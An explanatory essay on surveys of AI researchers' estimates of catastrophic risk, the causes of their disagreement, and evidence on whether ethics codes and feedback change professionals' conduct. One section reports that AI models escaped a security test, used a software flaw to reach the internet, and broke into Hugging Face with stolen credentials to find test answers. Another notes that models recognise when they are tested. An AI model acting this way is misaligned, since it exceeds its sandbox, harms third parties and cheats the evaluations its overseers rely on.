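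A member of the team reported this finding in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose headline continued "Our survey suggests not". But a question about researchers' greatest worry can't show that they are unconcerned about existential risk. A homeowner may think the house has a 5 percent chance of burning down one day and still worry most about the mortgage. Similarly, every AI researcher could put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent without any of them naming it as their greatest worry.

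Grace's respondents gave probabilities, and some also rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. About 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals were not set correctly ranked seventh by the share of people who chose "extreme". Researchers had the same main worries in both surveys, but only Grace's measured how likely they thought the worst outcome was.

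Taken literally, a 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than fake news is likely to cause. Someone who compared dangers by expected deaths, as one group of engineers did with the two imaginary factories, would name extinction first. Most researchers evidently don't compare them that way. They may have been imagining a loss of human control in which nobody dies, or something centuries away, since three of the four questions set no deadline. They may also not trust their 5 percent estimate enough to worry about it.

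The 3 percent figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Researchers read them and assigned each one up to three of 51 codes. Several codes cover neighbouring fears:

- existential risk, 3.4 percent ("Rogue AI taking over, human extinction")
- alignment and control, 4.0 percent (whether AI follows human values and stays under human control)
- advanced AI, 2.0 percent (superintelligent or sentient systems)
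- disempowerment, 1.0 percent (people losing their agency or sense of meaning to automation)

The four codes add up to 10.4 percent. Because one answer could receive several codes, the share of people with at least one of these worries is between 4.0 and 10.4 percent. At the top of that range, fears about losing control to AI would be about as common as malicious use, the most common single worry. But a fair comparison would also combine the codes for bad uses, and nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Some answers in the four codes may not express fear of catastrophe. The team's example for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

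In the survey, roughly 4 to 10 percent of AI researchers worried most about advanced AI escaping human control or displacing people. Researchers' main worries differed greatly depending on whether they thought AGI was inevitable. About 5 percent of those who did named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second.

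In all their worries about bad uses, the respondents placed the problem with the user, much as the deepfake developers did when they called technology neutral. But two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects.

### The dispute over the 2023 survey

Critics of the survey by Grace's team object mainly to its questions. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey focused on how much to worry, when a careful analysis of the risks would be more useful. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He said the questions invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. He also thought such talk distracts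 from more urgent problems.

O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They also point out that the group behind the survey, AI Impacts, focuses on existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it.

Grace replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The survey shows that some people who work in AI do worry about extinction. People had often said that none do, which would be a good reason for everyone else to relax if it were true. Governments also have to rely on some guess about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology, and Grace argues that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

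This is a good defence of asking the question, but it supports only a modest reading of the answers. If a third of AI researchers give disaster at least a 10 percent chance, the field does not consider the idea absurd. But van Erven is right that a question with no mechanism or date cannot tell us much about whether the chance really is 5 percent. Grace accepts part of this criticism. The FAQ calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and says it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind, because some wrote about other disasters.

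Worried researchers might also have been more willing to take part. Grace gives several reasons to think that this did not inflate the result much:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. Even if the missing people were all among the least worried, the median would still be 5 percent.
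- Only about 10 percent of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs.
- Those who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5 percent.

The fourth point is the most persuasive. Someone who has hardly thought about AI catastrophe is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire to warn the world about it. But many sceptics may still have stayed away because they dislike this kind of survey. When Grace's team asked people in 2024 why they were declining, 12 answered, and two mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. A small informal poll suggested that around 10 percent of non-respondents might have had reasons of this kind, though Grace thinks that unlikely. Even that share would not move the median far.

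Another objection is that people who write 5 percent may mean something much smaller. In a separate study, college graduates estimated AI's existential risk to be almost a million times lower after reading examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001 percent and wants a round number would write 0 or 1, not 5. AI researchers also handle probabilities more often than most graduates do, and those who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher figures. But nobody seems to have tried the lightning examples on AI researchers, though it would be easy.

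### Compared with the public and with risk experts

AI researchers are much more positive about AI than the public is. In the 2024 survey, 87 percent of researchers thought its benefits outweighed or matched its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. The 87 percent included 54 percent who saw more benefits and 33 percent who saw a balance (Tech Brew, 2025). In a 2023 survey of the British public, 57 percent thought the benefits outweighed or matched the risks, and 28 percent thought the risks were greater. The researchers were not all British, but O'Donovan's team found no substantial differences between its British respondents and the rest.

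AI researchers and the British public differ mostly over AI's benefits. More than a third of the public thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of researchers. But when both groups chose from a list of harms, they picked the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Makers of nanomaterials were similar in that they more readily saw new benefits than new risks in their materials.

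Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists for a 2025 paper that O'Donovan and colleagues summarize. About 8 percent of the scientists they contacted replied. The team sorted the scientists who replied and a sample of the public into groups with similar views.

| | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
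| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. O'Donovan's question only had people weigh risks against benefits, so the answers can't distinguish a scientist who thinks both are enormous from one who thinks both are small. Someone who worries a great deal about AI could therefore be among the 87 percent.

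In another 2025 study, the Pew Research Center compared the views of the public with those of 1,013 people it called AI experts. The experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. By contrast, the doctors whom Blendon's team surveyed about medical errors were far less supportive than the public of outside controls on their work.

When Grace's team asked 671 AI researchers how far concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55 percent said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They could be right about many of those concerns. But the nanoscientists who thought the public was irrational got their own information about toxicology from newspapers, so a researcher's confidence on this point is weak evidence.

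Peter Slattery, Alexander Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 people who study AI's dangers for a living. Their study, published in 2026, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. According to MIT Sloan, the experts' estimates of catastrophic risk were far above the levels that safety standards normally tolerate. Their examples included people using AI to design biological weapons, and mass harm from systems that improve themselves. These experts are comparable to the toxicologists and other downstream scientists in the nanotechnology surveys. They know more than most AI researchers about how things go wrong, but many of them presumably chose the field because they were already worried. This selection effect could account for much of the difference between their views and those of other AI researchers.

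### Are the people closest to AI less certain?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment" to AI, meaning that the researchers closest to it are more uncertain. They cite MacKenzie's certainty trough in support.

Their own results fit poorly with the idea that closeness to AI brings doubt about it. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Companies train the largest models, so by that reasoning their researchers should have been more willing to take the public's worries seriously. The British public is also much further from AI than researchers are, yet much less enthusiastic about it. On a question about training data, 5 percent of researchers answered "don't know", against 25 percent of the public.

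The variety of worries in answers to the open question doesn't measure uncertainty, because one person can be certain that AI will destroy jobs and another certain that it will spread lies. To test MacKenzie's certainty trough, researchers would have to ask people at different distances from the same system how sure they are about the same facts. The company researchers are also a mixed group, since some of them apply other firms' models, and MacKenzie would put those people in the trough.

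Self-interest could explain why company researchers thought the public too worried, but it did not affect all their answers. When asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their text or images, 43 percent of industry researchers and 47 percent of academics said yes, which is not a significant difference. Such a rule would be expensive for some of the industry researchers' employers. Company researchers were also more likely than others to name hype as their greatest worry (7 against 4 percent), and none named environmental harm, compared with 2 percent of university researchers. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5 percent among both industry and university researchers.

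### Old answers about a new technology

Both large surveys took place before the advances of 2025 and 2026. Tech Brew noted in April 2025 that researchers answered the 2024 survey before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before giving an answer. Respondents to the 2023 survey answered less than a year after ChatGPT launched. Grace's team ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still listed the results as "coming soon".

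The surveys can therefore show how researchers reasoned about risk and how wording affected their answers, but they are poor evidence of what the field thinks now. Since the surveys, researchers who doubted that AGI would arrive may have changed their minds, and those who expected disaster from systems as capable as today's may have been reassured.

More recent evidence comes from smaller or differently chosen groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that a mixed panel of experts made in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the public said 2037. These forecasts of AI's abilities don't show how dangerous the respondents think it will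 be.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies that train the most capable AI models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. That is probably more people from such companies than answered either survey, but they chose to sign, so their number does not show what share of their colleagues agree.

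## Why do AI researchers disagree about the risks?

Individual estimates vary widely around the median of 5 percent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has put it below 1 percent. Both men know how AI systems work, so ignorance of the technology probably doesn't explain the gap.

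In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find exactly where optimists and pessimists about AI disagree. They collected what guests had said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and used language models to break each argument into its premises. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and in 7,526 of them the two arguments contradicted each other. About 40 percent of the underlying conflicts were over cause and effect, 26 percent over forecasts, 19 percent over present facts and 11 percent over values. Present facts made up a much larger share of the premises, at 39 percent.

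LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about whether safety measures can keep pace with AI and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually while countermeasures improve with it. For example, a personal AI assistant might block manipulation by other AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as perpetual motion, and that nobody gets a second chance after losing control. Whether people could recover matters a great deal because engineers made reactors and radiation machines safer largely by studying accidents.

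Podcast guests are a small, outspoken group, and what they argue in public may differ from what persuaded them. Human reviewers accepted without reservation 196 of the 200 extractions they checked, but checking whether a model extracted an argument correctly is easier than judging where two arguments conflict. Still, if the two sides mostly accept the same facts about today's systems, more such facts won't resolve their disagreement. Knowledge could matter in another way, since someone can understand current AI very well without having encountered the arguments about future AI.

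### Do the unworried know less?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

AI researchers' beliefs formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The researchers who saw AI as a tool were less familiar with AI safety terms and wanted artificial general intelligence sooner.

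One survey asked AI experts how well they knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek things that help it reach that goal, such as its own survival. Of the respondents, 63 percent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.) Those who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

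Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The data are compatible with that, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was only −0.23, which would account for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Someone can also accept an idea without knowing its name, and 51 percent of respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

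The only eight to ten safety researchers in the sample probably strengthened the correlation too, because knowing these terms is part of their job and they were far less sceptical than the other groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about the harder concepts in machine learning, so each group was better informed about its own subject.

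Field also had each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rate the nine statements again. Three were warnings about advanced technology by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay forecasts very rapid progress. The fourth was a WIRED article on AI misuse that did not mention general intelligence or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase, and the four passages had similar effects.

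This result weakens the ignorance account, because people who are calm only because they haven't heard an argument should worry more once they hear it. But the test was weak. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and groups that small could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. That is as large as the biggest gap between the forensic experts who thought opposite sides had hired them. The passages took less than five minutes to read, and many respondents may have already heard the arguments. Only about a tenth of those invited chose to take part in the survey, which was about AI safety.

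A longer event had more effect on newcomers. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke and took questions at Harvard for about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

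Some of the newcomers may have given a higher number because they felt the occasion called for it, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. The experts' answers are more useful here. If a well-argued, hour-long talk changes newcomers' answers and leaves experts' answers unchanged, unfamiliarity may explain why much of the public is undecided, but it does less to explain why experts disagree.

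### The view from inside the labs

People can also learn things from their work that they couldn't learn from an article. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up all the other dangers.

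The researchers disagreed about an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement of current systems. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One PhD student doubted that language models would produce the rare ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognize such ideas in advance. But where researchers worked did not fully predict their views, since one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

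The interviewees had their own theories about the divide:

- Lab researchers said they had watched AI improve at first hand, and had seen earlier arguments for a slowdown turn out to be wrong.
- Sceptics pointed out that labs answer to investors and so gain from exaggerating.
- Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and remembers decades of failed promises in AI. One PhD student said that raising the subject risked getting a reputation as a crackpot.
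- Some lab researchers said that people who already believed deeply in the technology tended to leave academia for the labs.

The 25 researchers variously attributed the disagreement to knowledge, interest, identity and selection. AI has since progressed at a pace closer to what the lab researchers expected than to what the academics did. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", and two days later it announced that an unreleased model had solved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. But an AI that does an intern's work is still some way from one that improves itself without people, the step the academics doubted most.

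The 20 out of 25 figure is weak evidence about AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found seven of their interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and reached ten through recommendations and personal contacts. "Industry" is a much wider category than "frontier lab". Company researchers in the large 2024 survey were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much, and Field's industry respondents were, if anything, slightly more dismissive of catastrophic risk than the academics were. If working close to the technology raises concern, it seems to do so mainly at the few companies that build the most capable systems.

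### July to September 2026

In the summer of 2026 many of those people voiced their concern in public. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a security test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models broke out of an isolated environment and found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* adds that the agents broke into at least one other company and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused training in response.

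A week later, employees of several rival labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,171 signers at first and more than 1,300 by September, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic. The statement warns that automated research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and it says each company is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks for government help with ways to slow down later but does not ask any company to slow down now. Some signers went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race towards it.

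In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says he expects AI to increasingly drive its own development. He says that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to do what is right by human standards.) He also reports that one of OpenAI's main safeguards, reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, is becoming less reliable. Yet he lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's top priorities, and OpenAI had begun training a model much more powerful than any it had released nine days before the essay appeared.

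Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

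In the nanotechnology surveys, makers saw less risk than testers and regulators did, so alarm among staff at AI labs is unexpected. But nanoscientists mostly read about toxicity in the news, while staff at AI labs see the failures themselves. Coxon said that models which know they are being tested are now "just a daily fact" of the work. Hubinger and Marks do the labs' equivalent of toxicology. Pachocki's job is to make the models more capable, so his alarm is stronger evidence against the nanotechnology pattern than theirs.

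### Alarmed and still building

Someone can believe that a technology is extremely dangerous and still have a reason to build it. Suppose a lab's staff put the chance of catastrophe at 12 percent if a rival leads the race and at 10 percent if their own lab does. Those estimates would give them reason both to be frightened and to carry on. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff reason in roughly this way, believing that no competitor would be as responsible.

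The argument's weak point is the two-percentage-point gap, which is the staff's opinion of how much more careful they are than everyone else. The trainee doctors made a similar judgement when they thought that drug companies' gifts influenced their colleagues but not themselves. If the staff of three labs each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least two groups are wrong. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead. Here professional loyalty may distort the staff's comparison with rivals more than their estimate of the danger.

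### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm?

Critics have long suspected that warnings of doom are a form of advertising. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) quotes an editor's remark that AI optimists and pessimists share a self-serving belief in the technology's gigantic power, because it makes their own work seem supremely important. There were also financial grounds for suspicion in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations that could approach $2 trillion for Anthropic and exceed $1 trillion for OpenAI.

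Coxon's resignation is a partial test of the charge that alarm about AI is mainly a way to raise a company's value. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak out. He is only one person, and he still had some stake and some reward, since he owned shares in OpenAI and his post had more than 115 million views. But if the charge were true, it would be odd for an employee to give up shares to express alarm.

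Warnings are weaker evidence when the speaker gives up nothing by making them. *Pacing the Frontier* commits no company to anything, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of warning the public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. Pachocki's essay calls for enforceable safety standards, but its strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that good AI must defend people against bad AI. A company that wanted to sell both the danger and the remedy would say much the same, though that does not make the argument false. OpenAI did make a real sacrifice when it paused training, but it was training a bigger model within weeks.

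Being calm about the risks can also help a researcher's career. Academics told Field and colleagues that they could lose respect by talking about an intelligence explosion, and one lab researcher thought academics could lose funding for it. Lab researchers said their leaders encouraged such conversations. Identity-protective cognition would therefore push academics towards doubt and lab staff towards alarm, which is roughly the pattern in the interviews. But first-hand experience of rapid progress would produce the same pattern, so the interviews can't separate the two explanations. A better test would be whether academics change their minds after a year in a lab, and whether lab researchers change theirs after returning to a university.

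Safety advocates also have an identity to defend. Their jobs, friendships and standing in the field often depend on the danger being real, and an advocate who came to think the risk was one in a million would lose a lot by saying so. The people who wrote the safety literature can also take comfort in the idea that sceptics disagree only because they haven't read it, much as nanoscientists took comfort in thinking the public irrational.

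There is little evidence that professional self-interest distorts the judgement of people who work on AI safety. In February 2026, 59 people who lead work on AI safety and existential risk answered a questionnaire before a private summit. They leaned very slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most closely associated with their field. They preferred to put more effort into stopping people from using AI to seize power, and only 15 percent chose technical safety research as one of the three areas that most needed more resources. People who were only protecting their own field would probably have answered differently. However, this is a limited test of bias, because they were mostly moving effort from one AI danger to another, and nobody's standing depended on which came first.

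### What recruitment does to a number

The same 59 people gave a median probability of 25 percent to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The table compares that figure with answers from two groups who came to similar questions in other ways.

| Group | Why they were there to answer | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | They had published at leading AI venues | 5% |
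| 59 leaders of existential-risk work, February 2026 | They were attending a summit on the subject | 25% |
| 89 members of the Harvard audience, March 2026 | They chose to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 50% before the talk, 70% after |

The questions differed. The leaders' question covered every cause of catastrophe, including nuclear war, while people answering the Harvard question were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. AI also advanced a great deal between 2023 and 2026, which may have raised everyone's estimates.

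Even so, the Harvard audience shows how much the results depend on who attends. Only eight of the 89 were academics of faculty rank or similar, and a quarter worked outside both science and academia. Their median estimate before Soares spoke was ten times that of the AI researchers. Their prior knowledge did not predict their first estimates, whereas in Field's survey the more familiar respondents were more concerned. Kestin and Soares name self-selection as a likely reason for the high figures.

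When people choose jobs that fit the views they already hold, two professions can end up far apart in their opinions, even if no one learns anything on the job or has an interest to protect. Suppose 1,000 graduates have read the same textbooks, and 100 of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent while the other 900 put it at 2 percent. If 30 of the worried graduates and nine of the others take jobs in AI safety, the median estimate among those 39 people will be 25 percent. That is more than twelve times the median of 2 percent among the 961 who went elsewhere.

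The summit's organizers acknowledged that they had surveyed a self-selected group. One critic thought the problem went further, because the organizers had invited people partly for their views and asked them to read memos by prominent members of the same circle. An organizer replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos. Selection also leaves much of the disagreement unexplained, since the leaders' answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The lowest answer matched the median among AI researchers in 2023.

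Selection also affects the labs, and it can raise or lower the average level of concern among their staff. When worried employees resign, as Coxon did, the remaining staff look calmer. Marks, however, has said that senior employees worry more. They may have learned more about the danger, or people who joined Anthropic early may have done so because they already feared AI. Both could be true, and a survey of current staff would not show how much each contributed.

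## Do information and ethics codes change what professionals do?

Field's five-minute warnings barely changed what AI researchers believed. Other cheap ways to make professionals more careful include codes of ethics, letters about patients who have died, comparisons with colleagues, and rules requiring advisers to declare their interests. Researchers have tested all of these in experiments, many of which used doctors because their prescriptions are recorded.

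### Codes and promises

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. To test whether the code guides ethical decisions, as the ACM intends, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting a job as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it with a link to the rest. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then answered 11 dilemmas, most based on real questions or news stories, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

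The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 43 percent were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 38 percent of those who had not.

This single experiment used one questionnaire and measured what people said they would do. With about 50 professionals in each group, chance alone could shift an answer by almost 20 percentage points either way, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The comparison group had also read a reminder about ethics. In other fields the evidence is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

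The students' memory of the news mattered more than the code. None of the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow such news may already be more scrupulous, but a real case may also be easier to apply than a principle.

A public promise might change what professionals do more than a code does. *Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing* (Meeker, Knight and colleagues, 2014) tested such a promise with 14 clinicians in Los Angeles. For 12 weeks, seven of them displayed posters in their examination rooms, with their photographs and signatures, promising to avoid antibiotics that would probably do more harm than good. Before the trial, both groups prescribed antibiotics at about 43 percent of visits for infections that antibiotics don't help. The rate fell to 34 percent in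 the poster group and rose to 53 percent in the comparison group, so the rise accounts for about half of the 20-point effect. The posters went up in flu season, which may explain the rise. With seven clinicians in each group, one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the gap, and this is only a single trial.

### Letters about a patient's death

Doctors who prescribe opioids often see the patients who return for more, but when a patient dies of an overdose, the doctor may never learn why the visits stopped.

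Jason Doctor of the University of Southern California and his colleagues tested whether clinicians prescribe fewer opioids after learning that a patient has died of an overdose. According to NIH's *Learning about fatal opioid overdoses changes prescribing behavior* (2018), they identified 170 people who had died of overdoses in one California county, and 861 clinicians who had prescribed opioids to them. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, received a letter from the county's chief deputy medical examiner. It named the dead patient and gave advice on safer prescribing, in a tone meant to be supportive. Over the next three months, opioid prescribing fell 9.7 percent more among these clinicians than among those who received no letter.

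In *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing*, Doctor, Stewart and colleagues (2023) followed 809 of the clinicians for longer. Between the fourth and twelfth months, the difference in opioid prescribing was 7.1 percent, though the confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 13.8 percent. Clinicians who had received the letter were still starting fewer new patients on opioids, but the early drop in high-dose prescriptions had not lasted.

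The letter's effect was small compared with a decline that was happening anyway. By those later months, weekly prescribing had fallen 57 percent from the year before the trial in the group that got no letter and 60 percent in the group that did. The researchers measured prescriptions rather than deaths, and a smaller dose is not always better for someone in severe pain.

The trial can't show which part of the letter worked, because a single letter combined several possible influences. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have felt watched, responded to an official's authority, or found the harm easier to bring to mind.

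Los Angeles County later made such letters compulsory, so *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing* (Doctor, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of the letter among 541 clinicians. One version added a plan for what to do when the next patient arrived in pain, and opioid prescribing fell about 13 percent more among clinicians who received it. Because both groups got a letter, only the first trial provides evidence that a letter is better than no letter.

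### Comparison with colleagues

Doctors can also learn how their own habits compare with other people's. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes a trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, which began with 18 months of attempts to cut unnecessary antibiotics. All the clinicians received some education on the guidelines. Some practices also received one or more of these measures:

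- Software suggested other treatments when a clinician was about to prescribe an antibiotic.
- Software asked the clinician to write a justification for the antibiotic.
- A monthly e-mail compared the clinician's rate of unnecessary prescriptions with that of the best performers.

Unnecessary prescribing fell from 24 to 13 percent of visits even in practices that received only the education. The justifications lowered it by a further 7 percentage points and the e-mails by a further 5. The suggested treatments had no statistically significant effect.

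The researchers then stopped all three measures and watched for another year. The table shows the percentage of visits that ended in an unnecessary antibiotic prescription.

| | When the measures stopped | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Education only | 14.2 | 11.8 |
| Suggested treatments | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Written justification | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| Comparison with the best performers | 4.8 | 6.3 |

Written justification had looked like the stronger measure, but most of its advantage disappeared within a year. Only the clinicians who had received the comparison e-mails still did significantly better than the education-only group. The researchers suggest that these clinicians had come to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity. If so, professional identity can make people more careful as well as more defensive. Debra Goff, a pharmacist who was not involved in the study, thought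 that doctors are competitive and that nobody wants to be a "low performer".

The improvement lasted less well at 31 clinics run by the University of Pennsylvania, where about half of it disappeared after a programme of education and monthly feedback ended. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* reports that clinicians there prescribed antibiotics at 35.2 percent of visits before the programme, 23.0 percent during it, and 28.9 percent in the 14 months after it.

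Xu, Brown and colleagues combined 56 randomized trials of this kind of feedback in *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*. They found that it cut antibiotic prescriptions by 11 percent and unnecessary ones by 23 percent, although results varied a great deal between trials. In a Canadian trial with 3,465 high prescribers, summarized in NHS's *Effect of Antibiotic-Prescribing Feedback to High-Volume Primary Care Physicians*, a single letter comparing doctors with their peers cut prescribing by 5 percent.

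*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025), the largest review, covers every kind of medical practice. It includes 292 randomized trials in which someone measured clinicians' performance and reported it back to them. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points, so if 50 in 100 patients had been getting the recommended care, about 53 would get it afterwards. A quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss, and another quarter showed a gain of at least 8.6 points. When the reviewers gave larger trials more weight, the average gain was 6.2 points.

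Feedback produced larger gains when clinicians had been doing badly, when it concerned an individual rather than a team, when a colleague the clinician already knew took part, and when it came with a plan. Comparing clinicians with the best performers helped, but comparing them with the average did not. Many trials combined feedback with education or reminders, so feedback may not have caused all of the gains.

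### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Codes, letters and feedback are aimed at the professional, whereas disclosure is supposed to give the person receiving the advice a reason to discount it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure.

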